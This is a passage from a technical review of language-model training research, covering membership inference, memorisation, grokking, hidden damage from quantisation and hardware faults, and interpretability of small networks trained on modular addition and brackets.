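Membership inference tries to determine whether a particular text was in a model's training data, even if the model can't reproduce it. The simplest version flags texts with a low loss, but "Once upon a time" has a low loss in any decent model. A stronger test, the likelihood ratio attack (LiRA), compares the model with reference models:

1. Train many reference models of the same design, each on a random half of a large pool of text.
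2. For each text, collect the losses of the reference models that trained on it and of those that did not.
3. Measure the target model's loss on the text and calculate which group it fits better.

Suppose reference models that trained on a text have an average loss of 2.90 nats on it, those that didn't average 2.95, and both groups have a standard deviation of 0.02. A target model with a loss of 2.91 is half a standard deviation from the first average and two from the second. Assuming normal distributions, that loss is about 6.5 times as likely if the model trained on the text as if it didn't.

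Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 models, each with up to a billion parameters, to test this method. They measured success by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen training text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unseen one, which is 0.5 for random guessing. With 128 reference models and one training pass over a typical amount of data, the AUC stayed below 0.7 at every model size.

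The highest scores were also unreliable. Of the 1,000 texts that the test most strongly identified as training data for a 140-million-parameter model, 287 were not in its training data. Half of the texts in the pool were training data, and precision falls when that share is lower. For example, if a test flags 1% of training texts and 0.1% of unseen ones, 91% of its flags are correct when training texts make up half of the candidates, but only 9% are correct when they make up 1%.

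*Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) reports a large drop in precision for this reason, at least for models trained in ways that limit overfitting. The texts flagged at the strictest thresholds also varied considerably between runs, although the overall ranking remained informative.

Membership inference tests whether a model was trained on a text, while extraction tests whether the model will reproduce it. Hayes and colleagues tried to extract the 713 texts that the membership inference test had correctly identified. Even the easiest to extract had about a 1 in 100,000 chance of appearing in one attempt, so a 90% chance of success would take about 230,000 attempts. Training on a text may therefore make a model slightly better at predicting it, even if the model is very unlikely to write it out.

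### Repetition, size and seed

Repetition has the clearest effect on memorisation. Wei and colleagues inserted each text a random number of times, so differences between the groups are unlikely to come from some texts being easier. The table shows how well the simple loss test distinguished inserted texts from ones left out, for an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens.

| Copies in training | AUC, obscure books | AUC, invented biographies | AUC, exam questions |
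|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| 16 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| 64 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 256 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

This test can barely detect a single copy, but in models trained on 100 billion tokens, one copy of a test question with its answer raised accuracy on three benchmarks. *Memory Dial* (2026) varies how strongly training pushes a model to memorise. It finds that frequent passages have lower loss than rare ones at every setting, on average over three seeds.

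Memorisation depends on how many copies of a text there are relative to the rest of the training data. When Wei and colleagues trained on five times as much text without adding copies, the models memorised less on nearly all of the tests. Hayes and colleagues kept the number of training tokens fixed but made two passes over half the data instead of one pass over all of it, which raised the AUC from 0.620 to 0.744.

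Larger models memorise more from the same data. Wei and colleagues could detect memorisation after fewer copies of a text in 8-billion-parameter models than in 1-billion-parameter models. Hayes and colleagues found that larger models were easier to attack when all the models trained on the same number of texts. When the amount of data grew in proportion to model size, the attack's AUC varied irregularly with size. It was 0.699 at 85 million parameters, 0.547 at 489 million and 0.654 at 604 million.

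The evidence conflicts on whether models memorise text better early or late in training. When Wei and colleagues inserted texts only in the first quarter of training, the final model had forgotten them, while texts inserted only in the last quarter were easier to extract than texts spread throughout. In *Apertus*, by contrast, the most strongly memorised book passages from the earlier stage of training were remembered better than those from the later stage. The two stages used different passages, and the training run was far longer than Wei and colleagues', so it is hard to say why the results disagree.

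Chance affects which texts a model memorises. For the 140-million-parameter model, the probability that LiRA correctly identified a given training text had an average standard deviation of 0.143, so many texts could be flagged in one run and missed in another. The published version, *Exploring the Limits of Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Large Language Models* (Hayes and colleagues, 2025), concludes that many of these decisions are statistically indistinguishable from a coin flip. Some of that instability may come from the test rather than from what the models stored. An overall rate can hide differences between individual cases, much as with the jailbreaks that Chang and colleagues studied.

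*Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) breaks down the changes in each passage's loss by training step and by the weights responsible. This breakdown predicted memorisation better than the cross-entropy loss alone, especially in larger models and early in training.

### From memorised answers to a general rule

A network that has memorised its training data can later learn the rule behind it. Researchers call this grokking, and often study it with modular addition. With the numbers 0 to 96, for example, 60 + 50 gives 13, because the count returns to 0 after 96. There are 9,409 ordered pairs of numbers to add. A network trained on half of these pairs can memorise their answers and still get almost all the others wrong. Long after it fits the training half perfectly, it may begin to answer the other half correctly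 too.

The training loss barely changes during this switch because it was already close to zero. Grokking is therefore clear evidence that, of two networks with the same training loss, one can use a table and the other a rule. It is not evidence that this can happen when held-out loss is equal, because held-out loss falls sharply when the network learns to answer the unseen sums.

In *Grokking in Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2026) looked for something similar in OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts language model with 7 billion parameters. They took ten equally spaced checkpoints and counted a training text as memorised once its loss became low and stayed close to its final value. They grouped texts by when this happened, then paired each group with test questions on similar subjects. They lightly instruction-tuned each checkpoint before testing it.

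In mathematics, improvement on the questions came long after the loss on the paired texts had settled. The delay was 120,000 steps for texts that settled by step 5,000 and 485,000 steps for texts that settled at step 370,000.

Li and colleagues then examined each text's pathway, which is the sequence of experts that process it from layer to layer. They measured how many changes would turn one text's pathway into another's. For example, the pathway 3, 7, 1, 4 is one change away from 3, 7, 2, 4. After the loss had settled, the pathways of different texts became more alike, and the experts chosen in neighbouring layers became more similar. Both measures correlated strongly with benchmark results. Li and colleagues interpret this as a shift from storing texts separately to using knowledge that many texts share.

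The changes in the pathways are good evidence that a model's computation can keep changing after its loss on particular texts has settled. The evidence for grokking is weaker. OLMoE trained on most of its data only once, so at step 5,000 it had not yet trained on most of the texts that counted as memorised. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and attribute the low loss to the model combining what it had already learned, which many researchers would call generalisation. They also grouped test questions by when the model began to answer them consistently, so each group was bound to show an improvement at that point.

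The loss on other texts could also have fallen while the benchmark scores rose, in which case the scores did not improve at equal overall loss. With only ten checkpoints of one model, almost anything that changes steadily during training will correlate with steadily rising scores.

Truong (2026), in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*, used the addition task again to test whether checkpoints with similar training loss and weight norm (the overall size of the weights) would respond alike to further training. Truong sorted 114 checkpoints from 20 runs into six groups by these two measures, then continued training from each checkpoint six times, three with weight decay tripled for 200 steps and three without the change.

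After 500 steps, the effect on held-out loss differed consistently between checkpoints in the same group. Excluding differences between whole runs, 93% of the variation came from the checkpoints and 7% from chance in the continued training. Two networks with similar training loss and weight norm can therefore be at different points in their development. But the checkpoints were grouped without matching their held-out loss, so some may already have been closer to learning the rule.

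Truong also tried to find checkpoints in different runs that would react alike, using 15 measurements of their weights, internal vectors and gradients. Using these along with the loss and weight norm improved the matches by 16%, but 30% of the control tests, which shuffled the measurements between runs, did at least as well.

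## Compression and faults that damage abilities

When two training runs differ in ability, the cause could be the seed, the data, the recipe or some combination of them. Compression allows a cleaner comparison. Engineers alter a copy of a finished model so that it needs less memory or computation. The original and the copy share a training run, so any difference between them comes from the alteration. Comparing them shows how much damage to an ability can go unnoticed in the average loss, though it can't show what a second run would have learned.

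### How rounding removes small values

Quantisation, a common kind of compression, stores or computes a network's numbers with fewer bits. One simple four-bit method represents each number as a whole number from −7 to 7 multiplied by a step size. It sets the step to one-seventh of the largest absolute value in a group, then rounds each number in the group to the nearest multiple of the step.

Suppose a layer receives the numbers 70, 4, −3 and 2. With a rounding step of 10, the last three round to zero. Engineers call the range that rounds to zero, here −5 to 5, the deadzone. A single large value widens the deadzone for every other number in its group by increasing the step.

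Rotating the numbers before rounding reduces this problem because it spreads the large value across all of them. The rotation in the table adds and subtracts the four numbers in four different patterns, then halves each result.

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70 | 4 | −3 | 2 |
| Rounded directly | 70 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rotated | 36.5 | 30.5 | 37.5 | 35.5 |
| Rotated, rounded and rotated back | 72.3 | 2.7 | −2.7 | 2.7 |

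After the rotation, the step is only about 5.4. The small numbers keep their signs and roughly their sizes, while the large one becomes slightly less accurate. How much these errors raise the loss depends partly on the model's sharpness, but even a small rise can accompany a large decline in a particular ability.

### Perplexity and lost facts

In *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove*, Sathyanarayanan and Xu (2026) rounded the inputs to every linear layer (a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix of weights) in four models with roughly 2 to 4 billion parameters each. They then asked each model 2,000 closed-book questions, which it had to answer from memory.

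In 33 of 34 pairs of quantisation settings for the same model, the setting with the higher perplexity also lost more closed-book accuracy. Scores on an artificial test of looking up items in the prompt gave the correct order for only 27 pairs. Perplexity is therefore a good way to choose between similar quantisation methods.

Perplexity was a worse guide to the size of the damage. At the best settings, perplexity rose by 6% to 16%, while closed-book accuracy fell by 10% to 23%. These percentages are hard to compare, because a given rise in perplexity doesn't imply a particular fall in accuracy. For Llama-3.2-3B, a 7% rise in perplexity is a rise of 0.07 nats in loss, which is only about 3%.

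After quantisation, each model lost between 139 and 164 correct answers and gained only 44 to 58 new ones. The lost answers were mostly to obscure questions. As a rough measure of obscurity, Sathyanarayanan and Xu counted how many of the other three original models could answer each question. When none of them could, quantisation removed 43% to 51% of a model's correct answers. When all of them could, three of the four models lost 6% to 9%, and Qwen3-1.7B lost 19%.

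Quantisation removed far more obscure answers than well-known ones, even among answers that the models had given with similar confidence, so low confidence alone does not explain the difference. Removing such facts barely changes the average loss, as Lu and Zhang's networks with 4-bit arithmetic also showed.

### Errors of the same size

If only the size of the rounding error mattered, random noise of the same size would do the same damage. Sathyanarayanan and Xu tested this by replacing the error with Gaussian noise. The table gives their results for Llama-3.2-3B on TriviaQA, one of the two closed-book question sets. The tuned version clips the largest values so that the others can be rounded in finer steps.

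| Version of the model | Perplexity | Loss in nats | TriviaQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 7.81 | 2.06 | 56.2% |
| Four-bit inputs, tuned | 8.36 | 2.12 | 50.3% |
| Four-bit inputs, untuned | 8.84 | 2.18 | 44.6% |
| Noise as large as the untuned error | 8.94 | 2.19 | 20.1% |

The last two versions differ in loss by only 0.011 nats, but the noise reduced accuracy 3.1 times as much as the rounding did. This is strong evidence that two versions of a model can have nearly the same loss and very different factual knowledge. However, the gap may be unusually large. On Qwen3-1.7B, the noise lowered accuracy by 14.0 percentage points and the rounding by 10.7, although the noisy version had slightly lower perplexity.

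Another control kept the size of every rounding error and randomised only its sign. On both models, this damaged closed-book answers about as much as the real rounding did. The extra harm from Gaussian noise therefore seems to come from how it distributes the error among the inputs.

These models all used rotation. Without it, signs matter much more, because the deadzone pushes every small value in the same direction, towards zero. Suppose a layer adds 100 inputs of 0.4 and the step is 1. All the inputs round to zero, so the sum falls from 40 to 0. If each error of 0.4 had a random sign instead, most would cancel and the sum would typically be off by only about 4.

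Sathyanarayanan and Xu found this pattern when they quantised the output of one block of layers to three bits. The actual quantisation error left the models with 0.1% of their ability to continue a repeated sequence. The same errors with random signs left 70%, and Gaussian noise of the same size left 68%. When they quantised whole models to four bits without rotation, 93% to 98% of the inputs to one type of layer rounded to zero. With a full rotation, about 20% did, and losing those values mattered little because they were so small.

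Structured errors like these may harm one ability much more than they harm ordinary prediction, so perplexity can fail to rank models correctly on that ability. A six-bit version of Qwen3-1.7B without rotation had a loss 0.05 nats higher than a four-bit version with rotation, but its accuracy on TriviaQA was 11 percentage points lower. That accuracy was about the same as that of another version whose loss was 0.11 nats higher than the six-bit version's. The other three models showed no such gap in closed-book accuracy, and Sathyanarayanan and Xu can't explain why.

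In one experiment, Sathyanarayanan and Xu compared two altered versions of Qwen3-4B, and the one with lower perplexity was worse at looking up items in a short prompt. They studied one type of layer whose inputs were only partly rotated, and tested the effect of values that rounded to zero separately from the effect of rounding errors in the rest. Deleting the values that rounded to zero raised perplexity from 7.35 to 10.14 but did not reduce the model's lookup ability. The other rounding errors raised perplexity only to 8.04 but reduced accuracy on the same test by 7.7 percentage points.

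### Answers that change while accuracy stays the same

Compression may change many of a model's individual answers even if it leaves accuracy unchanged. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) counted "flips", which are answers that change from right to wrong or the reverse. They compared six quantisation methods on seven benchmarks. Accuracy stayed within about 2% of the original model's, but for all except one method the share of answers that flipped was much larger than the change in accuracy, reaching 13.6%.

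Compression can correct as many answers as it spoils. Dutta and colleagues explain this with the top margin, the gap between the probabilities of a model's two most probable options. A small error from compression can change the model's answer only if the margin is narrow, and margins are usually narrower when the model is wrong. After four-bit quantisation, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 changed 5.0% of its correct answers and 13.2% of its incorrect ones on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge with four options per question.

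Suppose such a model starts with 600 right answers and 400 wrong ones. About 30 right answers become wrong, and about 53 wrong answers change. If a third of those 53 become right by chance, the model gains 18 right answers, so accuracy falls by only 1.2 percentage points. In practice, more than a third become right, because a model's second choice is often sensible.

Gains and losses on individual tokens can cancel in the loss in the same way. Dutta and colleagues compare quantisation to adding symmetric noise to each token's log probability, which would leave the average unchanged. The analogy is only approximate, because a model's probabilities have to add up to 1, so random noise in the scores that produce them tends to raise the average loss slightly. Dutta and colleagues recommend reporting the KL divergence between the original and the compressed model, which is never negative, so changes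 on different tokens can't cancel.

Newer models show flips too. In *One Model, Two Precisions*, Khan and T (2026) tested Qwen3-0.6B on 8,398 multiple-choice questions. An eight-bit copy scored 49.5% and a six-bit copy 49.8%, but the two gave different answers to 15.8% of the questions. Even the eight-bit copy differed from the 16-bit original on 5.0% of the questions. These figures include changes from one wrong answer to another, whereas Dutta and colleagues don't count such changes.

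A flip is weaker evidence of damage than a lost fact, because a model that was almost guessing loses little when its guess changes. Closed-book questions have no answer options to pick from by luck, which is one reason Sathyanarayanan and Xu found so many more losses than gains. Dutta and colleagues tried to show that flips matter by having GPT-4 rate longer conversations. GPT-4 scored all six compressed versions of the 70-billion-parameter model 0.2 to 0.6 points out of 10 below the original. But it also scored one compressed version of a smaller model 0.35 points above its original, so some of these differences are probably noise in the ratings.

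### A shared order of failure

Narrow margins also help to predict which abilities fail first. In *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression*, Wang and Bagci (2026) damaged eight models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, in seven ways. Four were random, such as adding noise to the weights or removing whole layers. The other three were compression methods: Wanda and SparseGPT, which delete the weights that seem least useful, and GPTQ, which quantises the weights. Wang and Bagci tested the models on 16 tasks with short answers, including sums, capital cities and common-sense questions.

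They measured how much of its original ability a model kept on each task, after subtracting the score expected from guessing. If accuracy on four-option questions falls from 85% to 55%, for example, the model has kept half of its ability, because guessing alone would score 25%. They then fitted the formula

share of ability kept ≈ e^(−nh)

Here h is the strength of the damage, which is the same for every task, and n is the fragility of the task, which stays the same as the damage increases. With h = 0.5, a model keeps 78% of its ability on a task with n = 0.5 and 37% on one with n = 2. With h = 1, it keeps 61% and 14%. The model gets worse at both tasks as the damage increases, but it always keeps more of its ability on the less fragile one.

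Abilities were similarly fragile under different kinds of damage. Within one model, the median correlation in fragility was 0.90 between two kinds of random damage and 0.875 between compression and random damage. Abilities with a narrow margin failed earlier, and the margin explained about 63% of the differences in fragility between tasks. This fits a simple account in which an answer survives until the error exceeds its margin.

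Wang and Bagci also counted how often answers appeared in an open collection of training text. The models lost rare answers before common ones under all seven kinds of damage. This agrees with Sathyanarayanan and Xu's result, although the two studies measured rarity differently.

The answer format also affected how much damage a model could tolerate. Models could still choose the correct option after they had lost the ability to write it, and they failed even sooner when they had to write it twice. At intermediate levels of damage, 83% of the responses marked wrong in the write-twice format broke the required template, and most of those still contained the right answer. A strictly scored test can therefore make a model seem to have lost knowledge when it has mainly lost the ability to follow the format. Wang and Bagci recalculated 13 published rankings of which tasks are most fragile, correcting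 for guessing or comparing tasks in the same format. Nine of the rankings weakened, disappeared or reversed.

Two of the paper's preregistered predictions failed, and these failures limit the result. Under GPTQ, abilities failed in an order similar to the same model's order under random damage, but the order hardly matched from one model to another (median correlation 0.095, compared with more than 0.92 for each of the other two compression methods). Longer tasks, such as writing code or reasoning step by step, also didn't keep a consistent place in the order.

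Much of this damage was severe enough to be obvious, so the study doesn't compare models at equal loss, but it does show where to look for hidden damage. After measuring a compressed model on four tasks, Wang and Bagci could predict its accuracy on the other twelve with a typical error of 11 to 12 percentage points, compared with 20 to 21 points when assuming that all abilities decline equally.

### Experts that stopped contributing

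Faults during training are harder to study than compression because there is usually no undamaged copy to compare with. Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) describe such a fault in a mixture-of-experts model with about 60 billion parameters. Each mixture-of-experts layer had 768 experts, eight of which processed any given token. In the lower layers, the experts' weights shrank to less than a tenth of their initial size. Training and validation loss kept falling normally, and the usual measures of how evenly the model shared tokens among its experts looked healthy.

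The size of the weights showed that something was wrong. Switching off all the selectable experts in an affected layer barely changed the model's quality, so those experts had been contributing almost nothing.

This happens partly because of ε, a tiny constant in AdamW. AdamW divides its average of recent gradients, m, by √v + ε, where ε prevents division by zero. If m and √v are both 10⁻¹⁰ and ε is the usual 10⁻⁸, the ratio is about 0.01 instead of 1. The gradients then hardly change the experts, while weight decay keeps shrinking them.

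Lowering ε or switching to Muon stopped the weights from shrinking, but results on later tasks did not improve to match, so normal-sized weights do not prove that an expert is useful. It worked better to make an early layer predict the next token by itself during the first few thousand steps, so that it had to learn something useful before later layers could do without it. In a 180-billion-parameter model, this raised the MMLU score by 2.8 points and improved validation loss. The average loss therefore contained some evidence of the fault, but the team could see it only by training another model.

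### The restart of SmolLM3

A fault in SmolLM3, an open model with 3 billion parameters, was similar in this respect. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) reports that the team trained the model for two days with no sign of trouble in the logs, as the loss fell and benchmark scores rose. But after about a trillion tokens, it performed worse than the smaller SmolLM2, with 1.7 billion parameters, had at the same point in training.

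Without SmolLM2's intermediate checkpoints for comparison, the team might have thought SmolLM3's rising scores were good enough. The main untested difference between the two runs was that the team had split SmolLM3's weight matrices between two processors because the model was too large for one. Both processors had used the same random seed, which made the initial weights in the two halves correlated. The team confirmed the cause by training a smaller model with and without the split. The split version had consistently higher loss and lower scores.

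They fixed the seeds and restarted, discarding about a tenth of the planned 11 trillion tokens of training. The falling loss curve had shown that the model was learning, but not whether it was learning as well as it should.

### Silent hardware errors

Processors can also give wrong results without warning, which engineers call silent data corruption. In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) obtained 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests for such errors. They paired each one with a healthy machine and trained the same model on both. The software they used produced identical results on healthy machines, so any difference within a pair came from the faulty hardware.

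Pretraining loss on the faulty machines was nearly identical to that on the healthy ones, but the weights drifted steadily apart. On one machine, the weights were identical to the healthy machine's until step 450, then diverged quickly. The rate of drift was similar on most machines, even though some made far more errors than others. Ma and colleagues conclude that an error mainly sets training on a different path, much as a tiny change to a checkpoint did in *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training*.

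When Ma and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B on the faulty machines, most of the resulting models were about as accurate as the one from a healthy machine, and disagreed with it no more than a model trained on the data in a different order did. The exception came from a machine on which the loss jumped near the end of fine-tuning on CosmosQA, a reading comprehension test. That model got every question wrong. On other machines, similar jumps came earlier and the models recovered.

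The matching losses are therefore better evidence that the runs learned different solutions than that they hid damage. But Ma and colleagues did not test the pretrained models for particular weaknesses, such as the jailbreaks that differed between Chang and colleagues' reruns, so a faulty machine could still have changed those weaknesses.

Other researchers insert artificial errors to control where and how often they occur. In *LLM-PRISM*, Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues (2026) simulated permanent faults in graphics processors across 7,664 training runs. Rare errors did little harm, but even moderately frequent ones could make training fail completely, depending on which circuit was faulty and which number format the run used. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd and Wiesner (2026) found that an error can look like ordinary numerical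 noise, cause a brief jump in loss or leave the weights permanently different. When their detector flagged a suspicious update, repeating that training step largely prevented the damage.

The size of a jump in loss is also a poor measure of lasting harm. *TrainSDC* (2026) found that errors in the part of attention that determines which tokens the model attends to did more persistent damage than errors elsewhere, while errors in several other parts caused larger but shorter changes in loss. Investigating only the biggest jumps could therefore miss the errors that do the most lasting damage.

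None of these cases shows how often training faults damage a model without affecting its loss. Jin and colleagues chose an unusually sparse design that made the collapse easier to see, and Ma and colleagues used machines already known to be faulty. Meta attributed six interruptions in 54 days of training to silent errors, and Google estimated that a silent error occurred every week or two while it trained Gemini. These figures include only hardware errors that somebody noticed, and unnoticed errors may have done more harm or none.

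## Looking inside the network

On a simple enough task, researchers can work out a network's algorithm from its weights and internal vectors. They can then check whether two equally accurate networks compute their answers in the same way, instead of guessing from the networks' mistakes.

### Two ways to add on a circle

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small transformers on the addition task from the grokking experiments, with the numbers 0 to 58. Many of the networks placed the numbers around a circle, like the hours on a clock face. The number a becomes the point

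(cos wa, sin wa), where w = 2πk/59

and k is a whole number that sets the spacing between neighbouring numbers. Adding two numbers then means adding two angles, and the networks had two main ways of doing it.

The Clock algorithm, which earlier researchers had discovered, multiplies the coordinates of the two points to find the point at the combined angle:

cos w(a + b) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb

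sin w(a + b) = sin wa cos wb + cos wa sin wb

It then compares this point with the point for each possible answer c. The comparison gives the answer's logit, a score that the network later turns into a probability:

Clock logit = cos w(a + b − c)

The Pizza algorithm avoids multiplying the inputs. It averages the two points, which gives the midpoint between them:

cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

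This midpoint lies along the line at half the combined angle, so the network has to double the angle. It can do so with the approximation |cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t. Absolute values are easy for a transformer, because one hidden unit can respond to positive inputs and another to negative ones. The result is

Pizza logit = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos w(a + b − c)

The extra factor doesn't depend on c, so both algorithms rank the answers in the same order unless the factor is zero. But the factor shrinks as a and b approach opposite sides of the circle and their midpoint approaches the centre. The table shows this for a 12-hour clock, with w equal to 30 degrees.

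| Sum | Clock logit of the correct answer | Clock lead over the next answer | Pizza logit of the correct answer | Pizza lead over the next answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 + 7 = 1 | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.97 | 0.13 |
| 5 + 8 = 1 | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.71 | 0.09 |
| 4 + 9 = 1 | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.03 |
| 1 + 7 = 8 | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

In the last row, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the exact centre of the circle. The midpoint of 2 and 8 is the same point, so a single Pizza circle can't be used to distinguish a sum of 8 from a sum of 10. With 59 numbers, no pair is exactly opposite, but some pairs come close. The networks avoid this problem by using several circles with different values of k, so that numbers nearly opposite on one circle are closer together on another.

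Zhong and colleagues checked this by removing circles. With three circles left, a Pizza network was right 91.4% of the time and a Clock network was always right. With one left, the Pizza network was right 32.8% of the time, and its accuracy fell to zero for particular values of a − b, while the Clock network's accuracy did not depend on a − b. The Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the Pizza network's logits with one circle left, compared with 75% for the Clock formula.

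Both complete networks had perfect accuracy, but Zhong and colleagues did not match their losses. The two networks also can't give exactly the same probabilities, because a network is less confident when the correct answer's logit leads by less. Even in the complete Pizza network, that logit depended strongly on a − b, so someone who grouped the losses by a − b could probably distinguish the two networks without looking inside. Looking inside helps explain the difference and predict which sums will fail first if the network loses some of its circles.

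The networks also differed in their attention, not just their seeds. The Clock network had ordinary attention, which can multiply its inputs, while the Pizza network gave every token the same fixed attention. When Zhong and colleagues varied the strength of attention between these extremes, networks switched from Pizza to Clock, and wider networks needed stronger attention to switch. Comparing the two networks is therefore closer to comparing two recipes than two seeds. The two algorithms also don't cover every solution. Among one-layer networks with perfect accuracy, only 34% arranged the numbers in circles. Others used lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later work.

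### When two algorithms count as one

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) reply that Clock and Pizza are two versions of the same algorithm. They start from the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from several remainders. For example, 14 is the only number from 0 to 14 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and 4 when divided by 5.

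A network that adds modulo 59 can't use this theorem directly, because 59 is prime. McCracken and colleagues argue that it uses an approximate version. The input to each hidden unit rises and falls like a wave around one of the circles, so the unit responds to a group of numbers that are close together on that circle, including the correct answer and some wrong ones. Other circles group the numbers differently, and only the correct answer gets strong support from all of them. McCracken and colleagues relabelled the numbers to allow for different values of k, and found that units from Clock networks, Pizza networks and simpler networks without attention had nearly the same waves.

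They also prove that a few circles are enough. Suppose a network adds up m waves with randomly chosen frequencies, and there are n possible answers. With probability at least ρ, the correct answer leads every wrong one by more than a fraction δ of its own score if

m > [2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)] / [ln(π/δ) − 1]

Four frequencies are enough to give an even chance of a 10% lead with 59 numbers, and eight are enough with 5,900. The number of frequencies in trained networks grew roughly with the logarithm of n. The account is more complicated for transformers with several layers, because McCracken and colleagues had to add waves that depend on a + b to describe the later layers.

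*Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) gives another reason not to separate Pizza and Clock networks too sharply. Yip and colleagues found that Pizza networks also use circles with twice the main frequency, which help when the two inputs are nearly opposite each other on the main circle and bring the logits closer to the Clock formula. Zhong and colleagues had noticed such circles but thought they contributed little to the final predictions. Yip and colleagues also worked out how the Pizza network doubles the angle. Each hidden unit contributes something like the area of a thin rectangle, and together the rectangles approximate an integral proportional to cos w(a + b − c). They confirmed their results on another 150 transformers.

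McCracken and colleagues compare Clock and Pizza to two programs that search a graph in the same order but store the list of places to visit differently. Both programs give the same answers, but one may run out of memory sooner, so whether they are "the same" depends on what someone wants to predict. Similarly, the difference between Clock and Pizza matters for predicting what happens when circles disappear, but not for ordinary sums. The most useful description of two runs is therefore the simplest one that still predicts the behaviour in question.

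### Attention patterns and brackets

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, tested whether the inside of a network could predict its behaviour on unfamiliar inputs. (They are not the team that looked for grokking in OLMoE.) They trained 270 small transformers to accept or reject strings of brackets. Two rules fitted all the training examples:

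- **The counting rule** accepts a string with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets.
- **The nesting rule** also requires every closing bracket to have an earlier opening bracket to match.

Both rules accept "(())" and reject "()))". They disagree about "())(", which has two brackets of each kind, but whose third bracket has no earlier opening bracket left to close. The out-of-distribution test consisted entirely of strings like this, which never appeared in the training data.

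All the networks reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar strings. On unfamiliar strings, some followed the counting rule, some mostly followed the nesting rule, and others fell in between. With the same settings, changing only the initial weights or only the data order could change the result by more than 90 percentage points.

Eighteen one-layer networks accepted an unfamiliar string if its first bracket was an opening one and rejected it otherwise. This shortcut is right for only about 75% of familiar strings, so the networks can't have been relying on it there. Li and colleagues suspect that it was left over from early training and affected only unfamiliar inputs. All eighteen had trained without weight decay, and weight decay might have removed it.

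To predict which rule a network would follow, Li and colleagues looked at its attention heads while it read familiar strings. In some networks, a head distinguished positions where more brackets had closed than opened from other positions. Counting alone doesn't require this information. Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head followed the nesting rule on most unfamiliar strings. Of the networks that did so, 68% had such a head.

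They then made predictions for held-out networks. They measured success by AUC, as in the membership inference tests. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Information used | Held-out networks with familiar settings | Held-out networks with new settings |
|---|---|---|
| Depth, width and weight decay only | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Presence of the head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General statistics about attention | 0.88 | 0.75 |

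When the training settings were familiar, looking only at those settings worked better than looking inside the network. The network's attention was more useful when the settings were new. It should also be more useful for comparing runs that differ only in their seed, since their settings are identical.

A second experiment was closer to that case. Li and colleagues trained 79 networks, which differed essentially only in their seeds, on the question-formation task that Qin and colleagues had used. The researchers looked for an attention head that, just before the question began, attended to the auxiliary verb of the main clause. Of the networks with this head, 76% followed the hierarchical rule, compared with about 40% of those without it. The published figures imply that about 67% of all the networks followed the rule, so the head is only a modest clue to how a run will behave.

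### Removing the pattern

A feature can predict behaviour without causing it, just as a falling barometer predicts rain. Li and colleagues tested for this by ablation, which means disabling part of a network and measuring the effect. They made every head in the bracket networks attend equally to all earlier positions, which erased the attention patterns they had used to predict behaviour.

The effect depended on the type of head. Some heads always attended more to the positions that broke the nesting rule. Networks with these heads followed the rule less often after the ablation, so the heads had probably been helping. Other heads switched between the two kinds of position depending on how the string ended. Networks with these heads followed the rule more often after the ablation, even though having such a head had predicted that a network would follow it. In the question-formation networks,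 disabling the predictive heads changed accuracy on unfamiliar sentences by less than one percentage point.

A head can therefore be a useful sign of a rule even if the head does nothing to carry out that rule, or interferes with it. Conversely, someone who tested the bracket ablation only on familiar strings might have wrongly concluded that attention patterns hardly mattered. The ablation lowered accuracy on those strings by only 0.6 percentage points on average, and its effects on familiar and unfamiliar strings were only weakly correlated (0.24).

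### Loss barriers

In both of these experiments, the researchers knew which rules to look for. Large language models are too complicated for that, so researchers also use comparisons that don't require a known algorithm. One method mixes the weights of two models, A and B. A mixture takes a share α of each weight from A and the rest from B, and the mixtures with α between 0 and 1 form a straight line between the models. With L for the loss, the loss barrier is

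barrier = the maximum over α of L(αA + (1 − α)B) − [αL(A) + (1 − α)L(B)]

If both models have a loss of 0.45 and the worst mixture has a loss of 0.80, the barrier is 0.35.

Two models can compute the same function and still have a large barrier between them, so a barrier doesn't prove that they compute different things. For example, suppose a network has two hidden units, each of which outputs its input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The first unit receives x, the second receives −x, and the network subtracts the second unit's output from the first's, so it always outputs x. Swapping the two units leaves the function unchanged but flips the sign of every weight, from 1 to −1 or from −1 to 1. Halfway between the two networks, all the weights are 0, so the mixture outputs 0 for every input.

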